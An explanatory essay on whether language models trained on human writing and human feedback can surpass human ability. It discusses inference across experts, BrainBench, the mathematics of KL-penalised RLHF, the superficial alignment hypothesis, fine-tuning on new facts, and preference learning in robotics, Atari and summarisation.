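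In all of these cases, though, someone knew the answer. In the chess example, 40% of the players had already found the best move. Cunningham's strictest standard for "superhuman" compares the computer with whoever answers each question best, so the computer can't meet it by cancelling errors or collecting specialist knowledge.

To meet that standard, the model has to infer something from what different people wrote. Cunningham shows how with two people who have each seen part of the world, and the same arithmetic works for a farm. Suppose a field yields 8 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation. One farmer has tried it without fertiliser and got 4 tonnes, and another has tried it without irrigation and got 6. Neither has tried leaving out both. From their records, a computer can work out that leaving out fertiliser lowers the yield by 4 tonnes and leaving out irrigation lowers it by 2.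 It can then infer something neither farmer knew, that the field should yield 2 tonnes without fertiliser or irrigation.

The inference relies on the two effects adding together, as they do in Cunningham's equation. If an unfertilised dry field grows nothing, the computer is wrong. The inference also relies on the farmers writing down only what they saw. If both also wrote down their guesses about every other case, Cunningham expects the computer to learn roughly the average of their beliefs, and it would do worse than each farmer on the cases that farmer had tried.

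Language models may not make this kind of inference reliably. Abreu and colleagues tested it with pairs of linked facts. For example, one expert might know which town a composer was born in and another which country the town is in, while nobody knows the composer's country of birth. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the separate facts, plus 80,000 examples of linked facts that individual experts did know. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. On linked facts that no expert knew, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. Rewording the training text in several ways raised the model's accuracy only to 37%.

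Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the connecting fact before answering. Writing out that fact splits a hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. So a model may have learned both halves of a discovery and still fail to combine them when asked for the result directly.

There is less evidence from real text. Cunningham notes that GPT-3 answers questions fairly well in Catalan, even though it was trained on only about 35 million words of the language. He infers that it can answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. That's plausible, but speakers of other languages presumably know the answers. He admitted in 2023 that he hadn't come up with a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

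### Regularities that no author stated

A model might also learn a pattern from people's records that none of them had noticed. Cunningham calls this better priors, meaning better assumptions about what kinds of pattern to expect. His example is a model trained on centuries of astronomical observations, recorded by people who didn't know that the planets move in cycles. Someone who assumes that tomorrow will be like the nearest day on record will make poor forecasts, but a model that is quicker to fit a repeating curve could make good ones.

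The wording of the prompt would then matter a great deal. Cunningham compares the question "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the unfinished record "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In the training text, people answer such questions with what they believe, so a good predictor gives their belief. They complete such records with what they saw, so a good predictor has to give Venus's actual position. The same model could therefore answer the question incorrectly but complete the record correctly.

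Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way. The nearest precedent he offered is that simple regression formulas have outperformed experts at some clinical judgements since the 1950s. But a regression on the few measurements used in those judgements is very different from a network trained on prose.

BrainBench provides better evidence. Luo and colleagues introduced this test in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that reports a different finding. Neuroscientists read both and chose the one they thought was real. For a language model, the researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) as the model's choice.

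The language models did better than the neuroscientists. They were also more likely to be right when the gap in perplexity was larger, so the gap works as a measure of confidence. BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues had tuned further on the neuroscience literature, did better still. That tuning only trained it on more text, with no reward based on the outcomes of experiments.

The BrainBench result is evidence against the claim that imitation can't take a model past the experts. An experiment's result isn't in the literature before the experiment is run, so a model that predicts it better than specialists do is getting more out of the existing literature than they are. The models may do this by integrating many "noisy yet interrelated findings", as the paper's abstract describes. BrainBench doesn't show whether that means finding a pattern nobody had stated, averaging over thousands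 of imperfect studies, or simply having read more studies than any person could.

Recognising a result is also easier than proposing one. A scientist had already thought of the experiment, run it and written down the answer, and the model only had to choose that answer over one alternative. A model could be very good at this and never suggest an experiment worth running.

A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), makes it less likely that the models succeed by reasoning as neuroscientists do. It reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. People don't read papers backwards, so these models had learned regularities in the literature in a way that no human author had.

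### When predicting is harder than writing

In the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it did. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that has read only "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still pick and multiply them easily, but no known method would let the model factor the product in a reasonable time.

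Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what they observed in the laboratory, while a model has to predict it. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. If a pupil adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the one, and writes 75, a model that expects "75" must have some grasp of addition and of where this pupil goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character.

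Language models overtook people at predicting ordinary web text some time ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports two experiments on pages from OpenWebText, one measuring how often the top guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. People did consistently worse on both measures than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then.

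This result confirms that models can exceed human level on the training task, but it is weaker evidence about general ability, since GPT-2-large wasn't an expert in anything. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

Yudkowsky claims more than this when he calls the training task "harder than being an actual human". Commenters on the essay objected that being human isn't a task with a fixed top score either, since people can always get better at predicting things or achieving their goals. A defender replied that the essay's argument requires only that the training objective keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The same is true of playing chess or computing digits of pi, but people who think training on human data must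 limit a model to human ability have overlooked this point.

The weaker point seems right, and it removes one argument for the data limit, but it doesn't show how capable any actual model will become. A model that could factor enormous numbers would have a slightly lower loss, but training won't necessarily find a way to do it. One commenter objected more generally that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach, which depends on the network, the amount of data and the computing power. Training may also use most of these on easier gains, such as learning which phrases are common, long before it gets to anything that no human understands.

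The argument also does not show that a model will tell people what it has learned. In the example of the pupil's homework, the better predictor writes the wrong answer.

### A world where everyone thinks the Earth is flat

In a 2026 interview with Wired, Silver imagined a language model trained in a world where everyone believes that the Earth is flat. He worried that the model would reproduce this error and have no way to correct it, however good it became at predicting human text.

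For a direct question, he is almost certainly right. If someone asks what shape the Earth is, the best prediction of the next word is "flat". This is the extreme case of the popular bad move, because everyone in the training text gives the wrong answer. Lowering the temperature makes no difference, and there are no specialists whose knowledge the model could collect.

But people who believe in a flat Earth can still write down what they see. Suppose the sun is directly overhead at noon in one town and 7.2 degrees from the vertical in another town 800 kilometres to the north. Someone could explain this on a flat Earth by placing the sun about 6,300 kilometres up. The sun would then be about 52 degrees from the vertical in a town 8,000 kilometres north of the first. On a round Earth, the angle grows in proportion to the distance, so it would be 72 degrees there.

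If the training text contained enough travellers' letters and almanacs with measurements of this kind, a model that used the round-Earth rule would predict the numbers better and so have a lower loss, even if each writer knew about only one town. This is the same situation as Cunningham's Venus example. The model could answer "flat" when asked the Earth's shape and still complete the travellers' records as if the Earth were round.

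No experiment has shown a language model doing this with a scientific fact that its whole culture had wrong. The linked-facts experiment gives some reason for doubt, since that model often failed to combine two facts it could recall. Much also depends on what people recorded. If nobody had travelled far enough, or if writers had adjusted their figures to fit their beliefs, the text would contain nothing for the model to find.

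Silver's example is therefore strongest when nobody had written the evidence down. If people had recorded it, the training data would limit the model's statements about the Earth's shape, but not necessarily its predictions. Even then, someone would have to think of asking for the angle at 8,000 kilometres, then go there and measure it to find out whether the model was right.

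## Does feedback training add knowledge or bring out what pretraining learned?

If half the people who write about a question believe a misconception, a base model trained on all their writing will give the false answer about half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to explain the purpose of preference training. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half its answers. Feedback could fix this without teaching the model anything about the subject, because the model already learned the correct answer in pretraining.

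If all feedback training works like this, then whatever limits the base model also limits the tuned one. The mathematics of RLHF and most experiments give this view some support, but both allow for more new knowledge than the usual summary ("pretraining teaches, RLHF formats") suggests.

### The optimum under the KL penalty

The formula for the best possible tuned model, which multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β), takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the old probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability and r(y) its reward. The RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is then

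J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Call their total Z. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL( π ‖ π\* )

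Z depends only on the old model and the rewards, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of π is π\*.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, one of which the old model almost never gives.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
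| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1 for A, 2.7 for B and 20 for C. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing by their total of 1.69 gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises C's from 20 to 403 and makes C, originally rare, the most likely answer.

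At β = 1, the best model gives C only 12% of the time, even though C has by far the highest reward. Always giving C would earn a reward of 3, but it would also make C 100 times as likely as before, which incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6. The net score would be −1.6, compared with 0.32 for the unchanged model and 0.52 for the best model.

The penalty keeps the tuned model's answers varied. Without it, the best model would always answer C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this happens even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior.

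They also note that sampling from the old model and discarding some of the samples gives the same distribution without any training. In the example at β = 1, one would keep every C, 14% of the Bs and 5% of the As. The remaining answers have exactly the probabilities in the table, but each one kept takes about twelve drafts. A perfectly trained RLHF model would thus write on its first attempt what the old model could already have written through repeated drafting and selection. This is the best theoretical argument that feedback brings out what pretraining learned.

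The changes can still be large. In the case of the misconception, a reward advantage of 3β raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 95%. An answer that the old model gives once in a billion attempts needs an advantage of about 20.7β to reach even odds, because the natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so the penalty would have done little to prevent this change. The required advantage is only about 0.41 points of reward, and by the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer an answer with that advantage 60% of the time.

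Reinforcement learning can in principle raise the probability of any answer whose probability isn't exactly zero. Language models give every possible answer some probability, so the practical obstacle is finding the right one during training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning sampled about eight answers per prompt, which gives an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability about an eight-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

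### Why real training can depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that training can freely set the probability of every answer to one prompt without affecting other prompts. A neural network can't do this because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to thousands of other prompts, including prompts that never came up in training.

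Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarise code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. If each prompt had been a separate problem, fine-tuning wouldn't have changed the model's behaviour on prompts outside the training set.

Because of this, training can make an answer much more likely even if the model never wrote that answer during training. Suppose the reward favours working through sums step by step, and the model learns this habit on easy sums. It may then solve a hard sum that it had a one in a billion chance of getting right when it answered immediately. The model could already do each step but not the whole sum, so whether to call this new knowledge is partly a matter of taste.

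Korbak and colleagues note that the formula's ideal distribution may be one that no setting of the network's parameters can produce, in which case training can only approximate it. They also acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why other researchers found that expected reward in RLHF runs rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

The "old probability" of an answer also depends on the prompt. GPT-3 did much better when its prompt included worked examples. An answer that is very rare after a bare question may be common when a well-written introduction comes first, and feedback training could make the model respond to the bare question as it already did with the introduction. So a low probability for one prompt is weak evidence that the base model lacked the knowledge.

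### How much the raters can tell the model

Another approach is to measure how much information the raters supply. There are K! ways to rank K answers without ties, so one ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits. For four answers, that is log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. For nine, it is 18.5 bits, which is less than one bit for each of the 36 possible pairs, because most of the comparisons follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, learning that A is above C adds no information.

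InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Their rankings therefore carried at most 152,000 bits (19 kilobytes) if every prompt had four answers, or 613,000 bits (77 kilobytes) if every prompt had nine. GPT-3's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes.

The useful amount was smaller still, because the contractors often disagreed. If two contractors agree on 72.6% of pairs, and either answer is equally likely to win, one contractor's choice provides only about 0.15 bits of information about the other's. The written demonstrations could hold more. Their 620,000 tokens carried at most 1.2 megabytes, given a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a model that already writes fluent English could have predicted much of that.

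The few bits that feedback provides can still transform a model's behaviour if they select among things it can already do. For example, a pretrained model given a writing exercise might do the exercise or continue the page with more exercises. Specifying which it should do takes one bit, but that choice affects its answer to nearly every request.

Under this bound, no model could have learned a list of 100,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers from InstructGPT's rankings, because the list contains about 3.3 million bits. If RLHF models can reproduce a very large number of separate facts, they must have learned nearly all of them elsewhere.

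But a small amount of information can also be important and new. If a base model can name 1,024 compounds that might treat a disease but can't identify the one that works, ten bits are enough to pick it out, and they would add knowledge the model lacked. Counting bits can't distinguish this from a change of tone. Counting bits also ignores what a model can gain through computation. AlphaZero started with the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and reached superhuman play by practising, without any further information from people. The bound therefore shows that raters can't have supplied much information, but what they did supply may still have been valuable.

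### A thousand examples and a set of exams

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning only teaches it what style of answer to give. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

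This was an impressive result for a thousand examples, but people preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. GPT-4 was built on a different and probably much stronger base model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from post-training. Although LIMA didn't test RLHF, it showed that very little supervision can turn a base model into a helpful assistant. That makes it less likely that InstructGPT's larger dataset was teaching the model its subject matter.

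OpenAI made a more direct comparison in its GPT-4 technical report, also from 2023. It tested the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of sampling answers to them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

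Multiple-choice exams suit a base model unusually well because it only has to continue the text with a letter, which doesn't require being a good assistant. They are therefore a fair test of stored knowledge, though they measure little else that people want from a model. An average can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others. Still, if RLHF had taught GPT-4 much law, chemistry or history, one would expect its average score to have risen by more than 0.3 points.

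The GPT-4 report also found that RLHF made the model's probabilities much less reliable. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. The reweighting formula makes the change unsurprising. If the old model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and raters prefer the likelier one by β points of reward, the new probabilities are 86% and 14%, even though the first answer is no more likely to be true than before.

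### Teaching facts the model didn't have

This evidence suggests only that fine-tuning didn't need to add facts, not that it can't. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when models are fine-tuned on new facts.

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and questions made from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples at a moderate temperature. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. These may include some facts that the model would have got right once in ten thousand attempts.

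They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. Since the training sets didn't contain the answers to the test questions, a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its performance on a separate development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to its performance. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and its test scores had dropped.

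| What the model was fine-tuned on | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Questions it had always got right, stopped early | Questions it had always got right, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts its top answer always got right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Facts its top answer sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Facts it never got right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

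The bottom right figure is alarming because, after memorising a set of facts that were new to it, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. A simple regression over all the training runs fits the same pattern, predicting a gain of 7.3 points of accuracy if the model learns a full set of known examples and a loss of 8.3 points if it learns a full set of unknown ones.

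So fine-tuning can add facts, since the model eventually learned all of them. But it does so slowly, and in this experiment it damaged what the model had learned before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings that may help explain the damage. When a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it tends to imitate the answers it learned for unknown examples. After it learns a new fact, it also becomes more likely to produce the names in that fact, even in unrelated contexts.

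The middle row fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing knowledge. Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time worked better than training on facts it always got right. The improvement came largely from other facts that it had got right only some of the time, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on the facts it always got right. The training seems to have taught the model to give more consistently the correct answers that it had previously given only sometimes.

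Gekhman and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and left preference training to future work. In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstrator can write down a fact that the model would never have produced. Raters in preference training usually compare answers that the model wrote, so the preferred answer is one it could already produce. If teaching the model unfamiliar facts causes the damage, the demonstrations in a pipeline like InstructGPT's seem riskier than the rankings.

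### How short a program will do

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have asked what "superficial" means. Some researchers took it to mean that a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance, then found that performance kept rising with more data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose a measurable definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity, at a chosen level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The program can be short if it can use a language model's weights without counting them toward its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis claims that many tasks that are complex on their own become simple when the program can use a pretrained model.

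Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built some programs that contained a prompt, some that contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others that contained a small set of extra weights. They used the model itself to compress the text in these programs, so only what the model couldn't predict added to a program's length.

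On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bits are the Python script, since the scripts for the prompting and example-based methods took between about 2,800 and 3,700 bits. The remaining bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic. For Olmo 3 7B, a 3,992-bit program raised its score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

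This is good evidence that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability. InstructGPT's rankings could carry at least 152,000 bits, which would be more than enough for this kind of selection.

The best performance required much longer programs. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the researchers needed about 5 million bits (roughly 0.6 megabytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3 megabytes) on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached 6 gigabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly helped any of these models, though the paper's conclusion describes the programs as shorter than a kilobyte.

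Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this collapse as a measure of post-training bringing knowledge to the surface, but it would also occur if post-training had taught the model a skill, such as arithmetic, from nothing. The tuned weights would then contain the skill, and a short program would be enough to use it. The two cases differ in how well short programs work on the model *before* post-training. With short programs, Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K before post-training, which favours the view that post-training brings the ability out. The evidence is less clear for smaller models and higher scores.

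Post-training also raised the best scores the researchers found. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program they found, of any length, got the pretrained model to the higher scores. They may have missed programs that would, since their results are only upper limits on complexity. Both models' post-training also included practice data for both tests, which could account for part of the improvement.

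The change can't be attributed to human feedback. Post-training used 37.5 billion tokens of data for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family, and Olmo 3's training included reinforcement learning from automatic checks. In most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also defined the pretrained model as the model after the first training phase, before midtraining on instructions and reasoning traces, so some of the change may have happened during midtraining.

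The results also partly support the critics. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, raised Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, but much larger programs barely improved on that. The last few percentage points may require far more information than the first fifty did.

### Changes inside the network

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked inside six base models and their post-trained versions to see whether they gave wrong answers because they lacked the information or because they failed to use it.

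Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. One test used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In all six base models, a probe could separate true statements from false ones perfectly. The models' own answers were less accurate. Laubrock scored them with d′, which measures how well a judge separates two classes. Zero is chance, a negative value means that the judge tends to get the classes the wrong way round, and the maximum here was 4.54. OLMo 2 scored 0.80. Apertus, a Swiss model, scored −0.88, as would happen if its answers depended on the city and the country but not on the word "not".

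Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2 to 3.36 and Apertus to 4.54, while the probes' accuracy stayed the same. It had much less effect on a set of statements about miscellaneous facts, where the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes and there was little unused information to bring out. Post-training did little unless the model already had information that it was using incorrectly.

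Post-training didn't always help. Laubrock also asked the models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes did well on this task too, but a classifier that only counted words did about as well, so the models hadn't necessarily learned anything deep about authorship. The base models' answers were often near chance, and post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average, though the effect varied a good deal with the model, the type of text and the wording of the question. In the models with released intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, and the preference stages usually added little. The study is therefore better evidence about post-training in general than about RLHF.

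To find where in the network post-training has its effects, Laubrock built hybrids, with the lower layers from one version of a model and the upper layers from another. When he restored the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers to their base version, its judgements of textbook summaries were again at least as good as the base model's, although the other 24 layers came from the fine-tuned model. If post-training only adjusted the format of answers, one might expect its effects to be in the last few layers, just before the output. Some hybrids performed better or worse than both of the models they came from, so the experiment is better evidence of which weights matter than of where the computation happens.

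He also copied internal activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at selected points. Copying only the layer 12 activations for the words of the negated statement transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a sentence with "not" in it, as well as how it uses that representation to answer. The same experiment on Apertus never transferred more than 23%, because most of the change in that model was at the positions after the statement. "Superficial" therefore describes the change in OLMo 2 poorly, even though the probe could already detect whether the statement was true before fine-tuning.

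Laubrock's final experiment comes closest to showing what a small amount of feedback does. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times, using the same 20,000 conversations each time. He added 1,994 news texts labeled as human or AI, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in another. The labels contain at most 1,994 bits of information, or about 250 bytes.

With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on newspaper articles and 1.39 on textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels, but it fell to −0.58 on short chat messages. The features that mark an AI's news articles tend to mark a person's chat messages, and the model applied what it had learned about news to both. Its answers on individual chats closely matched the output of a probe for news authorship that Laubrock had fitted to the base model (a rank correlation of 0.68). This suggests the labels connected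 the model's answers to a distinction it could already make, and that it kept using that distinction where it no longer worked.

Laubrock cites an earlier study by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found that post-training created a model's ability to recognise text it had written itself. Pretraining could hardly have supplied this ability, because the pretraining data contains almost nothing written by the assistant, which doesn't exist yet.

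## Can a model outperform the people who rate it?

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, as Karpathy's example of the paperclip poem suggests. This is the main reason to doubt the simplest version of the judgement limit, which is that a model trained on ratings can be no better than its raters.

Raters can help a model improve by recognizing excellent answers they could never write themselves. Suppose a model has learned from demonstrators to write excellent answers 5% of the time and ordinary ones 95% of the time. A rater who could not write an excellent answer approves 90% of the excellent ones and 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the rater approves 45 excellent ones and 95 ordinary ones, so 32% of the approved answers are excellent. If a second rater, who makes mistakes at the same rates but independently, checks those 140 answers, the share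 rises to 81%. A model trained to write what both raters approve would write excellent answers 16 times as often as the demonstrators did. Supervised fine-tuning copies the ordinary answers along with the excellent ones because it makes no such selection.

### Backflips and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate it, a person would have to control the force at every joint from moment to moment, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

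The robot started with random movements. A rater watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The rest of the training used a reward model and reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT's later did. As the robot improved, the rater saw its newer attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

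The researchers did the rating themselves and offered videos as evidence of the result. There was no demonstrator to outperform, but the robot did something its raters probably couldn't have made it do by hand. The amount of feedback seems to matter, because *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) reports that the same method produced only one backflip with 350 annotations.

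Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors who had read a sentence or two about each game compared 5,500 pairs of clips. The agents learned a good deal in most of the games, and in some they matched or beat an agent trained on the real score. The benchmark was not a human player, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents played better than the contractors.

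In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to pass other cars, which an agent that starts by driving at random hardly ever manages. Contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from much earlier. It outperformed the benchmark agent, although a different algorithm had done about as well using the real score. This is some evidence against Silver and Sutton's argument, because the score is a grounded reward and the contractors' opinions of two-second clips were at least as useful.

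The raters had to keep seeing new behaviour for this to work. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program standing in for the raters. In Pong, this sometimes led to very long rallies, because the agent avoided losing points but never tried to score. The reward model had not learned what winning looked like from the early clips.

### Comparisons with human writing

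Demonstrators are easier to find for language tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, more than half of them from a forum about relationships. The posts' writers had added their own short summaries, which served as demonstrations. Contractors then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and tuned the summarising model against it.

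Contractors preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. The researchers sampled from both models at a temperature of zero, so cancelling the posters' individual errors wasn't enough to make the larger model's summaries better than theirs. A tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

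Contractors trained to apply the researchers' criteria clearly preferred these models' summaries to the demonstrators'. But the demonstrators were not strong competition, because they were summarising their own troubles for free and had never seen the criteria. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford an equally expensive set of careful demonstrations, so we don't know how well a model trained to imitate good summarisers would have done. They also didn't report comparing the models' summaries with ones the contractors wrote, which would have tested whether the models could outperform their raters.

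*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested a model against better demonstrators. GPT-3 used a text-only web browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", quoting web pages in support. People using the same browser wrote about 6,000 demonstrations, following criteria very similar to the raters'. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers. In the best system, a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the demonstrations wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one.

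Raters preferred the chosen answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had minimal instructions and saw no citations, preferred the chosen answer to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time. Although higher, the second figure is less informative, because many questions on Reddit attract only a few careless replies.

The best system used human feedback without reinforcement learning, by having a reward model choose among 64 answers. The chosen answers beat the plain imitator's 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model beat the imitator 58% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, the plain imitator would have won only about 37% of the time against the demonstrators. Selection raised that to slightly more than half, using answers the imitator could already write. On factual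 accuracy, though, the system only roughly matched the demonstrators.

A newer paper, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), reports that annotators preferred a tuned model's peer reviews of scientific papers to real ones by human experts in 85% of comparisons. But the untuned version, a Qwen reasoning model, already won 80% of the time, so the final round of reinforcement learning can account for only five percentage points. The result also isn't a clean test of learning from human ratings, because the paper's title describes its reward as "objective". And annotators might well prefer a thorough-looking review to a brief one that found the fatal flaw.

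### Learning from bad demonstrations

People can also rank demonstrations instead of the model's own attempts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from a dozen demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which may all be poor.

Ordinary imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce demonstrations, whereas T-REX trains a reward model to give the better of two demonstrations a higher total score. It uses thousands of short excerpts, so a few rankings provide a lot of training data. In the Atari game Breakout, better players destroy more bricks, so the reward model can learn to give higher scores to screens with fewer bricks left. An agent trained on this reward can earn more by continuing to destroy bricks well past the point where the best demonstration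 ended.

In most of the Atari experiments, the demonstrators were partly trained game-playing programs. Brown and colleagues ranked their demonstrations by true score, then repeated the experiment with rankings from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Six workers compared each pair of videos, and the researchers used the most common answer. They measured the results by the game's own score.

| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained on true ranking | Agent trained on workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy on pairs |
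|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

Agents trained on true rankings beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and agents trained on the workers' rankings did so in five. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on true rankings learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations had shown. This success surprised Brown and colleagues, because the reward model's predictions for that game were poor when play was better than the demonstrations.

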